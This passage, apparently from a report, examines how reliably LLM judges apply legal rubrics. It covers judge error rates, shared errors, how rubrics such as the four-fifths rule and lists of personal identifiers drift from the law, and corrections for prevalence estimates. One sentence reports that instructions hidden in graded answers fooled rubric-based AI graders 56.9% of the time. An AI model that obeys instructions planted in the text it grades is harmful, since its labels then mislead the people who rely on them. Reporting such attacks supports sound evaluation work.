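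The models that judged US legal research were slightly stricter overall than the attorneys. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 partly because its wrong passes and wrong fails were the most balanced, so its overall pass rate (66.3%) was closest to the attorneys' (67.7%). That makes sense for estimating an average pass rate. But the attorneys marked about 110 of the 341 criteria as failed, and GPT-5.4 wrongly passed about 19 of those (17%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly passed about 10 (9%). Gemini would be the better choice for someone who mainly wanted to avoid approving bad legal answers.

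Error rates should therefore be reported separately for items that lawyers label "yes" and items that they label "no". A team can then also estimate how a model would perform where yeses are rare. In that test, GPT-5.4 missed about 10% of the yeses and wrongly labeled 17% of the noes "yes". Suppose a judge with the same error rates labels 1,000 posts, of which 100 are violations. It finds 90 of them but also flags about 153 lawful posts, so most of its flags are wrong. Its kappa is about 0.45, compared with 0.715 in the test. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts are violations, it finds 9 of them and flags about 168 lawful posts.

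A team that knows these error rates can correct its estimate of how common violations are, but not the individual labels. A platform that uses the labels to decide what to remove, or a researcher who trains a classifier on them, would still be relying on some wrong labels.

### Judges that agree with each other

High agreement among model judges, or between repeated runs of one judge, does not show that their verdicts are accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on general benchmarks, mostly by asking which of two chatbot answers was better. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%. Yet both gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, with a reliability above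 0.95.

The bias varied widely even within one company's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. A yes-or-no legal rubric doesn't compare two answers, so this bias may not affect it, but the order of the questions or of the examples in the prompt could have a similar effect. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* warns that small changes to the input can reverse an LLM judge's verdict. It also cites findings that LLM judges weigh quality criteria unequally and so score them inconsistently.

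Norman and colleagues also found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, matched the human label 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Correcting for chance probably explains only part of the gap. The raw figure excludes comparisons that humans considered a tie, and if the remaining labels were evenly divided between the two answers, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. Interpreting a raw agreement figure therefore also requires knowing which items were left out.

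The judges' rankings changed from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise objectively correct answers. A high rank on a general leaderboard is therefore a poor reason to choose a judge for a legal rubric.

In Raina and colleagues' study, three model judges from different companies and three senior law students graded GPT-5.4's written reasoning in the human rights cases. They scored how thoroughly it handled each of the four steps of the Court's test: whether there was an interference with free expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The model judges agreed with each other more (alpha 0.41) than the students did (0.09), but each model judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16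 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the model judges were consistent with "a shared model pattern rather than with human judgment".

That may be true, but the students' scores are too noisy to establish it. By the standard formula for averaging several raters, the average score of three people with an agreement of 0.09 has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a judge that measured the quality of the reasoning perfectly should correlate with that average at only about 0.48, so a correlation of 0.33 is respectable and 0.16 is poor.

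The students weren't careless either, since they were within one point of each other on 87% of the scores. Alpha was low largely because nearly all the scores were near the top of the scale. Both groups also ranked the three prompts in the same order. The judges clearly shared something that the students' scores didn't capture, which could have been a bias or a more consistent view of quality. Finding out which would require answers that differ more in quality, or more lawyers per answer.

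A Thai bar-exam study in Nagl's review gives clearer evidence of a shared error. Where the grading rules did not address a point, three examiners interpreted them in two defensible ways. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's. A panel of such judges would make the question look settled even though the examiners disagreed.

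Chen and colleagues argue that their results don't depend on the judge, because three other judges ranked the tested models almost exactly as Qwen did. These judges ordered about 99% of model pairs as Qwen did, compared with 90% for the experts. But the judges ranked 18 models, including four that scored below 20% and would come last under almost any grading, while the experts ranked a different set of six. Agreement on rankings also doesn't rule out a mistake that affects every model's answers equally.

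Teams can check for shared errors by counting the items on which every model judge disagrees with the lawyers. The three model judges of US legal research each disagreed with the attorneys' majority on about 13% of the 341 criteria. All three would be wrong together on fewer than one criterion if their errors were independent, and on more than 40 if they shared all their errors. Where the actual count is high, a majority vote adds little, and a lawyer should look at what the shared mistakes have in common.

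### Right labels for the wrong reasons

A model can also reach the same verdict as an expert for a different reason. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether chatbots' answers to patients left out important information. The models used rubrics that ranged from a three-point scale to a checklist specific to each question. The researchers compared the models' verdicts and explanations with clinicians' annotations.

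When a judge and the clinicians both considered an answer incomplete, the judge's reasons fully matched the clinicians' in 24.6% of cases, partly matched them in 45.2%, and were entirely different in 30.2%. In one example, a chatbot had advised a pregnant woman on lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't tell her to avoid weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge objected that it didn't mention warning signs and conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Revising the answer based on the judge's comments would not have addressed the clinician's concern.

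The verdicts were poor too. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen incomplete answer worse than a randomly chosen complete one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the judges reached 0.49 to 0.66. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

Giving the judges worked examples helped much less than F1 scores alone would suggest. For one rubric and dataset, Llama 3.3's F1 score for finding incomplete answers rose from 0.42 to 0.75, while its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. Its F1 rose because it flagged more answers and most answers in that dataset were incomplete, but it was no better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. A team tuning a prompt for a legal rubric could easily mistake such a change for a real improvement if it looked only at F1.

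These results may understate how well current models can judge. Two of the three models tested were open models with 70 billion parameters. The third was GPT-5 Mini, which also decided whether the reasons matched, after being given some examples that the researchers had labelled by hand. In one of the two datasets, clinicians wrote the criteria but GPT-4.1 applied them, so part of the "clinician" verdict came from a model. Judging what is missing from a medical answer is also harder than checking whether a listed item is present.

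This matters for legal labels because a judge that reaches the right label for the wrong reason can apply that reason to new items. If a judge flagged the post about too few synagogues being on fire because it mentioned a religion in an angry tone, rather than because it incited violence, the label would be right. But the judge would then wrongly flag lawful criticism of the same religion, and its kappa would still look fine if the test set contained little such criticism.

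Raina and colleagues found a difference of this sort in the human rights cases. The students gave their lowest scores for the fourth step, where the Court weighs whether a restriction was necessary. For two of the three prompts, the model judges gave their lowest scores for the third step, where the Court considers whether the restriction had a legitimate aim. In *Tergek*, the Court accepted that prison staff couldn't reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages, but GPT-5.4's answers missed this. A model judge that looked for weaknesses mainly at the third step would not help anyone notice the omission.

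A team can check the judge's reasons by requiring it to name the element that decided each label and quote the words that satisfy it. Nagl suggests having a program confirm that the quotation appears in the text. This catches invented quotations, but a person still has to decide whether the judge interpreted the words correctly.

A judge's explanation may also not reflect how it reached the label. GPT-5.4 used about 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of internal reasoning per human rights case, and OpenAI's interface returned at most a short summary of it. It is therefore also worth having a lawyer edit the post and check whether the judge's label changes. Replacing "synagogues" with "party offices" should change the label, because the target is no longer a protected group, but correcting the spelling should not.

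### When can a judge's labels stand in for a lawyer's?

The alternative annotator test is a better method for the overall comparison than setting a judge's agreement with a majority beside the lawyers' agreement with each other. It removes one human grader at a time and checks whether the judge is about as close to the remaining graders as the removed person was. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used it on solutions to German law exam cases. Three people graded each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. The judges had a reference solution and ten general criteria, such as how well the solution applied the law to the facts, so their task was somewhere between checking a lawyer's criteria and deciding the case alone.

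The main judge's scores correlated with the average human grade at 0.76, and its kappa for pass-or-fail decisions was 0.60. On solutions written by people, two of the six judges passed the test for replacing a single human grader. Passing this test is a stronger result than a high kappa alone because the test accounts for disagreement among the human graders.

But according to Nagl, the judge disagreed with the human graders most on presentation and on solutions that took a different route from the reference solution. German examination law forbids marking a defensible solution as wrong merely because it differs from the expected one. A judge could pass the test on average and still break that rule for the few examinees who took another route. The test should therefore be repeated on the unusual solutions, if there are enough of them.

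People may also write to influence the model judging their text. Nagl reports that 56.9% of attacks that hid instructions in an answer succeeded against graders that used rubrics. People have a motive to do this on social media, where they have an interest in how their posts are labeled. Length can also affect scores, though less obviously. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers when judges compared two answers, but a checklist that only awards points gives long answers more chances to earn them. In the US legal research benchmark, models that wrote longer answers tended to do better, which Drozdov and colleagues attribute to the models' ability rather than the length of their answers.

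An LLM judge that checks lawyer-written criteria can reasonably replace one of several lawyers if it passes the alternative annotator test, its two error rates are acceptable for the intended use, and a lawyer has reviewed its reasons and the errors it shares with other judges. The strongest judges probably come close to this standard on questions with fairly objective answers. The evidence that they can decide whether a legal definition is met is much weaker. Marino and colleagues' result is promising, but it rests on invented documents and a law that no court had interpreted. Until someone repeats it with real items and settled law, a judge's labels for terms such as "incitement to hatred" are better used to choose which items a lawyer should read. The lawyer should also read a random sample of the items the judge labeled lawful.

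## How have rubrics drifted from the law they were meant to track?

Even a grader that applies a rubric perfectly gives wrong legal labels if the rubric no longer matches the law. A rubric can drift when someone simplifies it, when people use it outside its original setting, or when the law changes. All three have happened to the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law that computer scientists turned into a general measure of fairness. Rubrics for "personal data" have drifted too, because many detection tools reduce the term to a list of identifiers.

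### What US law means by disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied Title VII to a company that required applicants to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black applicants more often. The Court held that such requirements can be unlawful even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

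The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

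As a formula:

liable = practice causes impact AND (NOT justified OR refuses a better alternative)

Only the first step is mainly statistical, and even that involves legal choices. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of hiring firefighters to serve Brooklyn. An analyst checking whether the process excludes women could compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some claims have failed because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population. Standard statistical tests can also conflict. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, one expert found no significant disparity using Fisher's exact test, while the other found one using a chi-squared test.

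### The rule in its original setting

The four-fifths rule is one paragraph of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted them in 1978 with three other federal bodies. Under the rule, the agencies will "generally" treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact, which Watkins and colleagues use as a synonym for disparate impact, if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Employers could tell from the rule when an agency was likely to scrutinize them.

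The same paragraph contains exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of candidates unusual. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can look at a longer period or at the same procedure's results elsewhere.

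Two examples show why the exceptions matter.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 2 of 10 | 4,500 of 10,000 |
| Selected from group B | 3 of 10 | 5,000 of 10,000 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Result of the ratio alone | Adverse impact | No adverse impact |
| Probability of a gap at least this large if group made no difference | 100% | About 1 in 700 billion |

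The small employer selected five people from two groups of equal size. The most even split of five is two and three, so even a lottery would have failed the ratio test every time. At the same selection rates, the gap would become statistically significant at the usual 5% level only with about 145 applicants in each group.

The large employer passes the ratio test, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between its two groups' selection rates. With an overall selection rate of 47.5%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.475 × 0.525 × 2/10,000), or 0.7 percentage points. The actual difference is 5 points, about seven standard errors. At group B's rate, the employer would have selected 500 more members of group A.

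According to Watkins and colleagues, courts give more weight to significance tests than to the ratio, and a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

### How a guideline became a fairness metric

In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), the computer scientists Feldman, Friedler and colleagues defined disparate impact as a property of a dataset. A dataset has disparate impact if

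P(yes | not in the majority group) / P(yes | in the majority group) ≤ 0.8

Watkins and colleagues reconstruct how the guideline was reworded into this formula. They start from the guideline's first sentence, which already omits the exceptions.

| Rewording | What it dropped |
|---|---|
| A low ratio "defines" disparate impact, instead of generally being evidence of it for federal agencies | The agencies' discretion and the rest of the legal test, including causation, justification and alternatives |
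| "Selection rate" becomes the rate of any positive outcome | The limit to employment decisions |
| "Any race, sex, or ethnic group" becomes a protected attribute with two values | Separate comparisons for each group |
| "The group with the highest rate" becomes the majority group | The possibility that a minority does best |
| The rule becomes a test of whatever dataset the user has | The choice of a relevant population |

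The third and fourth changes can reverse a result. Suppose 1,000 people from three groups apply for a job.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (majority) | 600 | 180 | 30% | 0.60 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| C | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.40 |

Under the guideline, groups A and C both fall below four-fifths of the highest group's selection rate. The formula combines B and C, which gives a selection rate of 35% (140 out of 400), and divides that rate by the majority's 30%. The result is 1.17, so the dataset passes even though the employer selected only a fifth of group C.

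Extending the ratio from hiring to any decision causes another problem, because someone has to choose which outcome counts as positive. If a bank approves 98% of one group's loan applications and 90% of another's, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which passes easily, even though the bank refuses the second group five times as often.

The ratio then spread through software toolkits that developers use to test their models for bias. Watkins and colleagues examined seven in February 2022, and six of them suggested an 80% threshold. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used it in a tutorial on medical spending. Aequitas applied it to other measures, such as false-positive rates, and gave a "pass" to models that met it. Audit-AI wrongly described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Microsoft's Fairlearn avoided both the threshold and the name "disparate impact". But Watkins and colleagues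 found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn's documentation and, seeing none, taken 80% from IBM's toolkit.

Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, explain that metrics comparing acceptance rates often allow a slack of 0.2 to match the four-fifths rule. They also point out that a company could satisfy any such metric by accepting equal shares of two groups, even if it chose carefully among the applicants from one and at random among those from the other.

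### Impact ratios in New York's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tool every year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group, so the city returned to the guideline's original reference group.

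The audit required by Local Law 144 covers only part of the first step of a disparate impact claim. It doesn't require a significance test, evidence that the tool measures anything relevant to the job, or a search for alternatives. The city also set no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. Even an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.9 can lose a case under Title VII.

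Readers who apply the four-fifths rule to these audits themselves will see many false alarms. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 groups. Suppose each group has 100 applicants and the tool selects people at random, with a 25% chance for everyone. The lowest selection rate divided by the highest will typically be about 0.55 by luck alone, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

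For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but the employer may use a much higher cut-off. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. At the median, the ratio of their shares is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, the ratio falls to 0.70. The published figure would then pass the four-fifths rule even though the employer's actual selection fails it.

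### Federal policy since 2025

The agencies whose practice the four-fifths rule described have largely turned against disparate impact liability. The stated aim of Executive Order 14281 (April 2025) is to eliminate this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

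In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race. On its reading, an employer has to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. Workers would have to prove that the practice itself caused the unequal results and that an equally effective alternative exists.

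The federal personnel office then removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines in a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines, according to the EEOC's summary of the plan.

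The statute hasn't changed. Crowell & Moring point out that the June opinion doesn't have the force of law, and a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* notes that private plaintiffs can still sue. This resembles the FDA's 2026 revision, in which officials changed their interpretation while Congress left the criteria alone. A toolkit that presents 0.8 as the EEOC's requirement was already wrong about the law in 2022 and now misdescribes the EEOC's behaviour too.

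The dispute is mostly about whether a hiring tool is job-related, which the impact ratio does not measure. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate impact law as a check on AI hiring tools. According to Burrows, the legal question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" If courts adopt the Office of Legal Counsel's interpretation, employers will be able to answer that question much more easily. Many tools that are unlawful under the older reading would become lawful with no change in their impact ratios.

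Treating the ratio as a target can also create legal risk. Several toolkits include a "disparate impact remover", which changes the data so that the ratio passes. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. A developer who adjusts a hiring model until it reaches 0.8, without considering whether the original model was justified, could face a similar claim.

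### Is the ratio still useful as a screen?

An employer can calculate the ratio of two groups' selection rates for hundreds of jobs without a statistician, and Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that regulators with limited resources use it outside court. The ratio also measures the size of a gap, which a significance test doesn't. If an employer selected 49.8% of a million applicants from one group and 50% of a million from another, the difference would be statistically significant, but the ratio would be 0.996 and hardly anyone would consider the gap worth investigating.

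The screen is more reliable when there are more applicants. If a fair process selects 25% of applicants and there are 100 in each of two groups, one group's rate will be below four-fifths of the other's about a third of the time. With 1,000 in each group, this happens less than 1% of the time. The ratio is a reasonable way to look for large gaps in large samples, as long as a low ratio leads to an investigation and a high one isn't taken to rule out a problem. Publishing each group's number of applicants and selections beside the ratio would remove much of the difficulty, since anyone could then run a significance test.

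### Is personal data a list?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under one of its recitals, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. The answer therefore depends on what other people know or can find out.

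A list is much easier to apply. HIPAA, the US law on health information, lists 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, most dates, and places smaller than a state. Removing them all is one of two ways to de-identify a health record under HIPAA. Pilán, Øvrelid and colleagues explain in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) that the list made it easier to standardise the task for software, and that most research on detecting identifiers has been about medical records.

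Pilán and colleagues distinguish direct identifiers, such as a full name or phone number, from quasi-identifiers, which identify someone only in combination. Gender, date of birth and postcode together are enough to single out between 63% and 87% of the US population. HIPAA's list deals with that combination, because it covers full birth dates and at least the last two digits of a five-digit postcode. But there is no limit to the kinds of detail that can act as quasi-identifiers, so no list can include them all. Consider this invented record:

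> The patient is a 52-year-old vet who was born in the Netherlands, moved to Ireland in 2009 and plays the cello in an amateur orchestra. He is being treated for alcohol dependence.

The record passes HIPAA's list, which allows ages under 90, years without a day or month, and places at least as large as a state. It also contains no name or number unique to the vet. But suppose Ireland has 3,000 vets, of whom 1 in 100 was born in the Netherlands, 1 in 40 is 52 years old, and 1 in 50 plays in an amateur orchestra. If these facts are independent, the expected number of vets who fit the description is 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.025 × 0.02 = 0.015, so he is almost certainly the only one. His clients would recognise him at once, and a stranger might find him from a professional register and some orchestra websites. The record is therefore personal data under the GDPR's test, and it is also sensitive data.

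The American rule also requires that an organisation relying on it have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the person. A detector that searches only for the 18 types on the list leaves out this condition, much as the fairness toolkits left out the exceptions to the four-fifths rule.

### A rubric closer to the legal test

Pilán and colleagues designed their benchmark around whether a reader could identify someone. It contains 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which describe people's lives in much more varied ways than medical records do. Twelve law students in Oslo annotated the introduction and statement of facts in each judgment. For each judgment, they received the name of one person to protect. Where possible, they worked on cases from countries whose language they knew, so they would understand the background.

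The students first marked every piece of personal information and assigned it to one of eight types, such as a place, a date or a demographic attribute. Software had suggested some of the markings, but about 24% of the final ones were corrections or additions by the students. They then decided whether each item had to be masked to conceal the person's identity, considering whether a motivated adversary could plausibly learn the same fact from public sources. They also marked confidential information, such as religion or health, and linked different mentions of the same person or thing. Finally, pairs of students checked each other's work.

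*Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) reports that 63% of the annotated words and symbols in the finished corpus are quasi-identifiers and only 4.4% are direct identifiers. The students left the rest, about a third, unmasked. A tool that removes only names and numbers would therefore miss most of what they masked. But removing every date and place would delete many details that don't help identify the person, making the text less useful for research.

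The benchmark also simplifies the law. The students masked information about other people only if it could help identify the person they were protecting. A witness's name could therefore stay in the text, and the text would still be personal data under the GDPR. The original judgments are public, so anyone could find one by searching for a distinctive phrase that the students left in. The labels are useful only if we assume the adversary won't do this. Neither simplification matters much for comparing anonymisation tools, but a company that trained a tool on these labels and used it on customer emails would need to mask everybody.

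### The same text in two people's hands

The EU Court of Justice's September 2025 decision in *EDPS v SRB* made text-only detection even harder. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB hadn't told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

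The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. But it also held that coded data aren't always personal data for everyone. If the recipient can't realistically identify the people behind the codes, the data may not be personal for the recipient, even though they are for the organisation that holds the key. The SRB's duty to inform the commenters depended on its own position when it collected the comments, not on Deloitte's.

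The same comment can therefore need a different label for each holder. Labeling every coded comment "anonymous" would be wrong for the SRB, while "personal" could be wrong for Deloitte. A rubric needs to cover who holds the text, what other information they have and how they could get more. An annotator can't determine any of this from the comment alone.

### Which kinds of drift can an agreement score reveal?

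The two cases involve three causes of drift, which can occur together.

| Cause | Examples | Likely effect on agreement between graders |
|---|---|---|
| A part stands in for the whole | The impact ratio for disparate impact; 18 identifiers for identifiability | Rises, because the part is easier to judge |
| Reuse in another setting | An employment ratio for medical spending; labels that protect one person for texts about many | Falls if the questions no longer fit the items, otherwise little change |
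| The law or its interpretation changes | The federal retreat from disparate impact; *EDPS v SRB* | None |

Agreement between graders can hide the first cause. Two programs that calculate an impact ratio from the same table will always agree, whatever a court would decide. Human annotators can also agree closely, as in a dataset of medical records cited by Pilán and colleagues. Its annotators followed an expanded version of HIPAA's list and agreed with each other at a word-level F1 score of 0.93. Models have since scored over 0.98 on it, but Pilán and colleagues warn that such benchmarks may overestimate how well a tool protects privacy. In their own corpus, several students annotated 274 of the judgments because the task is subjective. A team that chose its rubric by agreement alone would probably pick the HIPAA-based list.

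Reuse is a little easier to notice. If annotators disagree about which outcome is "positive" when a model selects patients for extra monitoring, the team could realize that the question was written for a different purpose. But often annotators don't disagree. They can agree that a tweet is abusive even when hardly any abusive tweets are punishable as incitement.

When the law changes, annotators who still follow the old guideline will agree with each other as much as before. They will also agree with the old reference labels, since lawyers made those under the old law. Measuring agreement with lawyers can reveal all three causes of drift, but only if the lawyers answer the legal question itself rather than the rubric's questions, apply current law, and judge items from the setting where the rubric is now used.

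## How can a rubric be tested against the law and kept current?

Lawyers who answer the legal question without the rubric give a team something to test the rubric against. The procedure has six steps:

1. Trace each of the rubric's questions to its legal source.
2. Have lawyers label a sample of items without seeing the rubric.
3. Compare their labels with the rubric's.
4. Find out why the labels differ.
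5. Revise the rubric.
6. Test the revised rubric on fresh items.

### From legal sources to fresh items

The first step needs no labels. For each question, the rubric's author records the words in the statute, guidance or court decision that support it, or notes that the question is the author's own choice. The author then checks that every phrase in the legal definition has a matching question. The five questions on the Illinois therapy ban fail this check because none of them covers the words "advertise, or otherwise offer".

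In the second step, the lawyers work from the legal definition and the relevant court decisions as of a stated date. They should get as much context as the team can collect, such as a chatbot character's profile or the company's advertisements, even if graders will see only the text. At least two lawyers should label each item independently, with the option to answer that both labels are defensible or that a fact is missing.

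If the lawyers used the rubric, they would test only its reliability. Lawyers who checked only whether each reply named a disease, for example, would agree almost perfectly with an LLM judge that did the same. If they instead applied California's definition without the rubric, they could notice that this check misses a reply that reads a woman's pregnancy test for her.

Another set of labels, from annotators who apply the rubric carefully, helps with the comparison in the third step. It lets the team distinguish a bad rubric from a bad judge.

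| Lawyers without the rubric | Annotators with the rubric | LLM judge | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Lawful | Lawful | The rubric omits part of the law |
| Lawful | Violation | Violation | The rubric is too broad |
| Violation | Violation | Lawful | The judge misapplied the rubric |
| Violation | Lawful | Violation | The rubric omits part of the law, and the judge didn't follow it |

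An ordinary accuracy score would count the last row as a success, even though the judge probably relied on its own idea of the legal term.

In the fourth step, the lawyers see the rubric for the first time and explain each mismatch. Some mismatches will come from lawyers' mistakes, missing facts or unsettled law, and these are no reason to change a question.

Before asking lawyers for more labels, a team can check the revised wording for ambiguity. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword each content policy without changing its meaning. An automated tool labelled the same content under both versions, and people reviewed only the items whose labels differed. The researchers then revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9. This method finds unclear wording but not legal errors, because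 two versions of the disease-name question would produce nearly identical labels even though both would be wrong.

The last step needs fresh items because a team that has just fixed 20 mismatches will find few left in the same sample. Even if the lawyers and the rubric agree on all of 60 fresh items, the true mismatch rate could still be about 5%. If they agree on all of 300, it could still be about 1%.

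### When violations are rare

Sensitivity is the share of true violations that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of lawful items that it clears. Suppose 1% of 10,000 chatbot replies are violations, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Violations | Lawful replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

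Only 15% of the flags are right, and the flagged rate of 5.85% is almost six times the true rate. The flagged rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for LLM judges:

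true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 0.01, the true rate of 1%.

If the team instead believes the specificity is 94%, the estimate is −0.0015 / 0.84, or about −0.2%, which is impossible. Even if all 10,000 replies were lawful, that specificity would produce about 600 flags, more than the judge raised. At 96%, the estimate would be 2.2%. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% gives 1.1%.

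### How many items should lawyers label?

A team estimates specificity from items that lawyers consider lawful. With 500 such items, chance alone will make the corrected rate in this example negative about one time in six, and with 2,000, about one time in 25.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. It weights uncertainty about specificity by the square of the share of lawful items, and uncertainty about sensitivity by the square of the share of violations. When 1% of items are violations, these weights are 0.98 and 0.0001, so almost all the labels used for the correction should go to lawful items. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot sample of each kind of item and using the error rates to divide the remaining labels.

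However, there may be a better way to use the lawyers' time when violations are rare. The table compares three ways of using 2,000 lawyer labels to estimate the number of violations among the 10,000 replies. The true number is 100, and "typical error" means the standard error.

| Use of the 2,000 labels | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Estimate the judge's error rates from 2,000 other replies, then correct its flagged rate | 63 replies |
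| Label a random 2,000 of the 10,000 and scale up the count | 20 replies |
| Label all 585 flagged replies and a random 1,415 of the rest, then scale up the second count | 8 replies |

The correction does worse than ignoring the judge. The most precise method uses the judge only to choose what the lawyers read. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a similar design. A risk score makes some items more likely to be sampled but is never used as a label, and weights compensate for the uneven sampling. The correction is more useful when violations are common. If 30% of the replies were violations, its typical error would be about 71 replies, compared with 92 for the random sample.

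A team that uses the correction should report an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The specificity was measured on only 94 of those pairs, so the true figure could plausibly be from 91% to 99%, a range that would make the correction useless for a violation that occurs 1% of the time.

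*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reduces the uncertainty by placing limits on the judge's error rates, but this introduces a small bias. The method helps most when human labels are scarce. For rare violations, though, a limit on specificity that is wrong by one percentage point could cause as much error as the wrong estimate above.

### Error rates measured on the wrong items

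The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the lawyers' sample as on the items it will label. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) report data that show how badly this assumption can fail. They labelled posts from the social network Bluesky under its content rules, then gave four models the same rules. One set of 1,000 posts was random, and Bluesky's own moderation had already labelled another 1,000 as harmful or sensitive. Specificity in the last row is calculated from the other figures.

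| | Random posts | Posts Bluesky had labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the researchers | 2.7% | 83.7% |
| Share of flags that were right | 31% to 55% | 87% to 88% |
| Sensitivity | 58% to 67% | 96% to 98% |
| Specificity | about 96% to 98% | about 25% to 33% |

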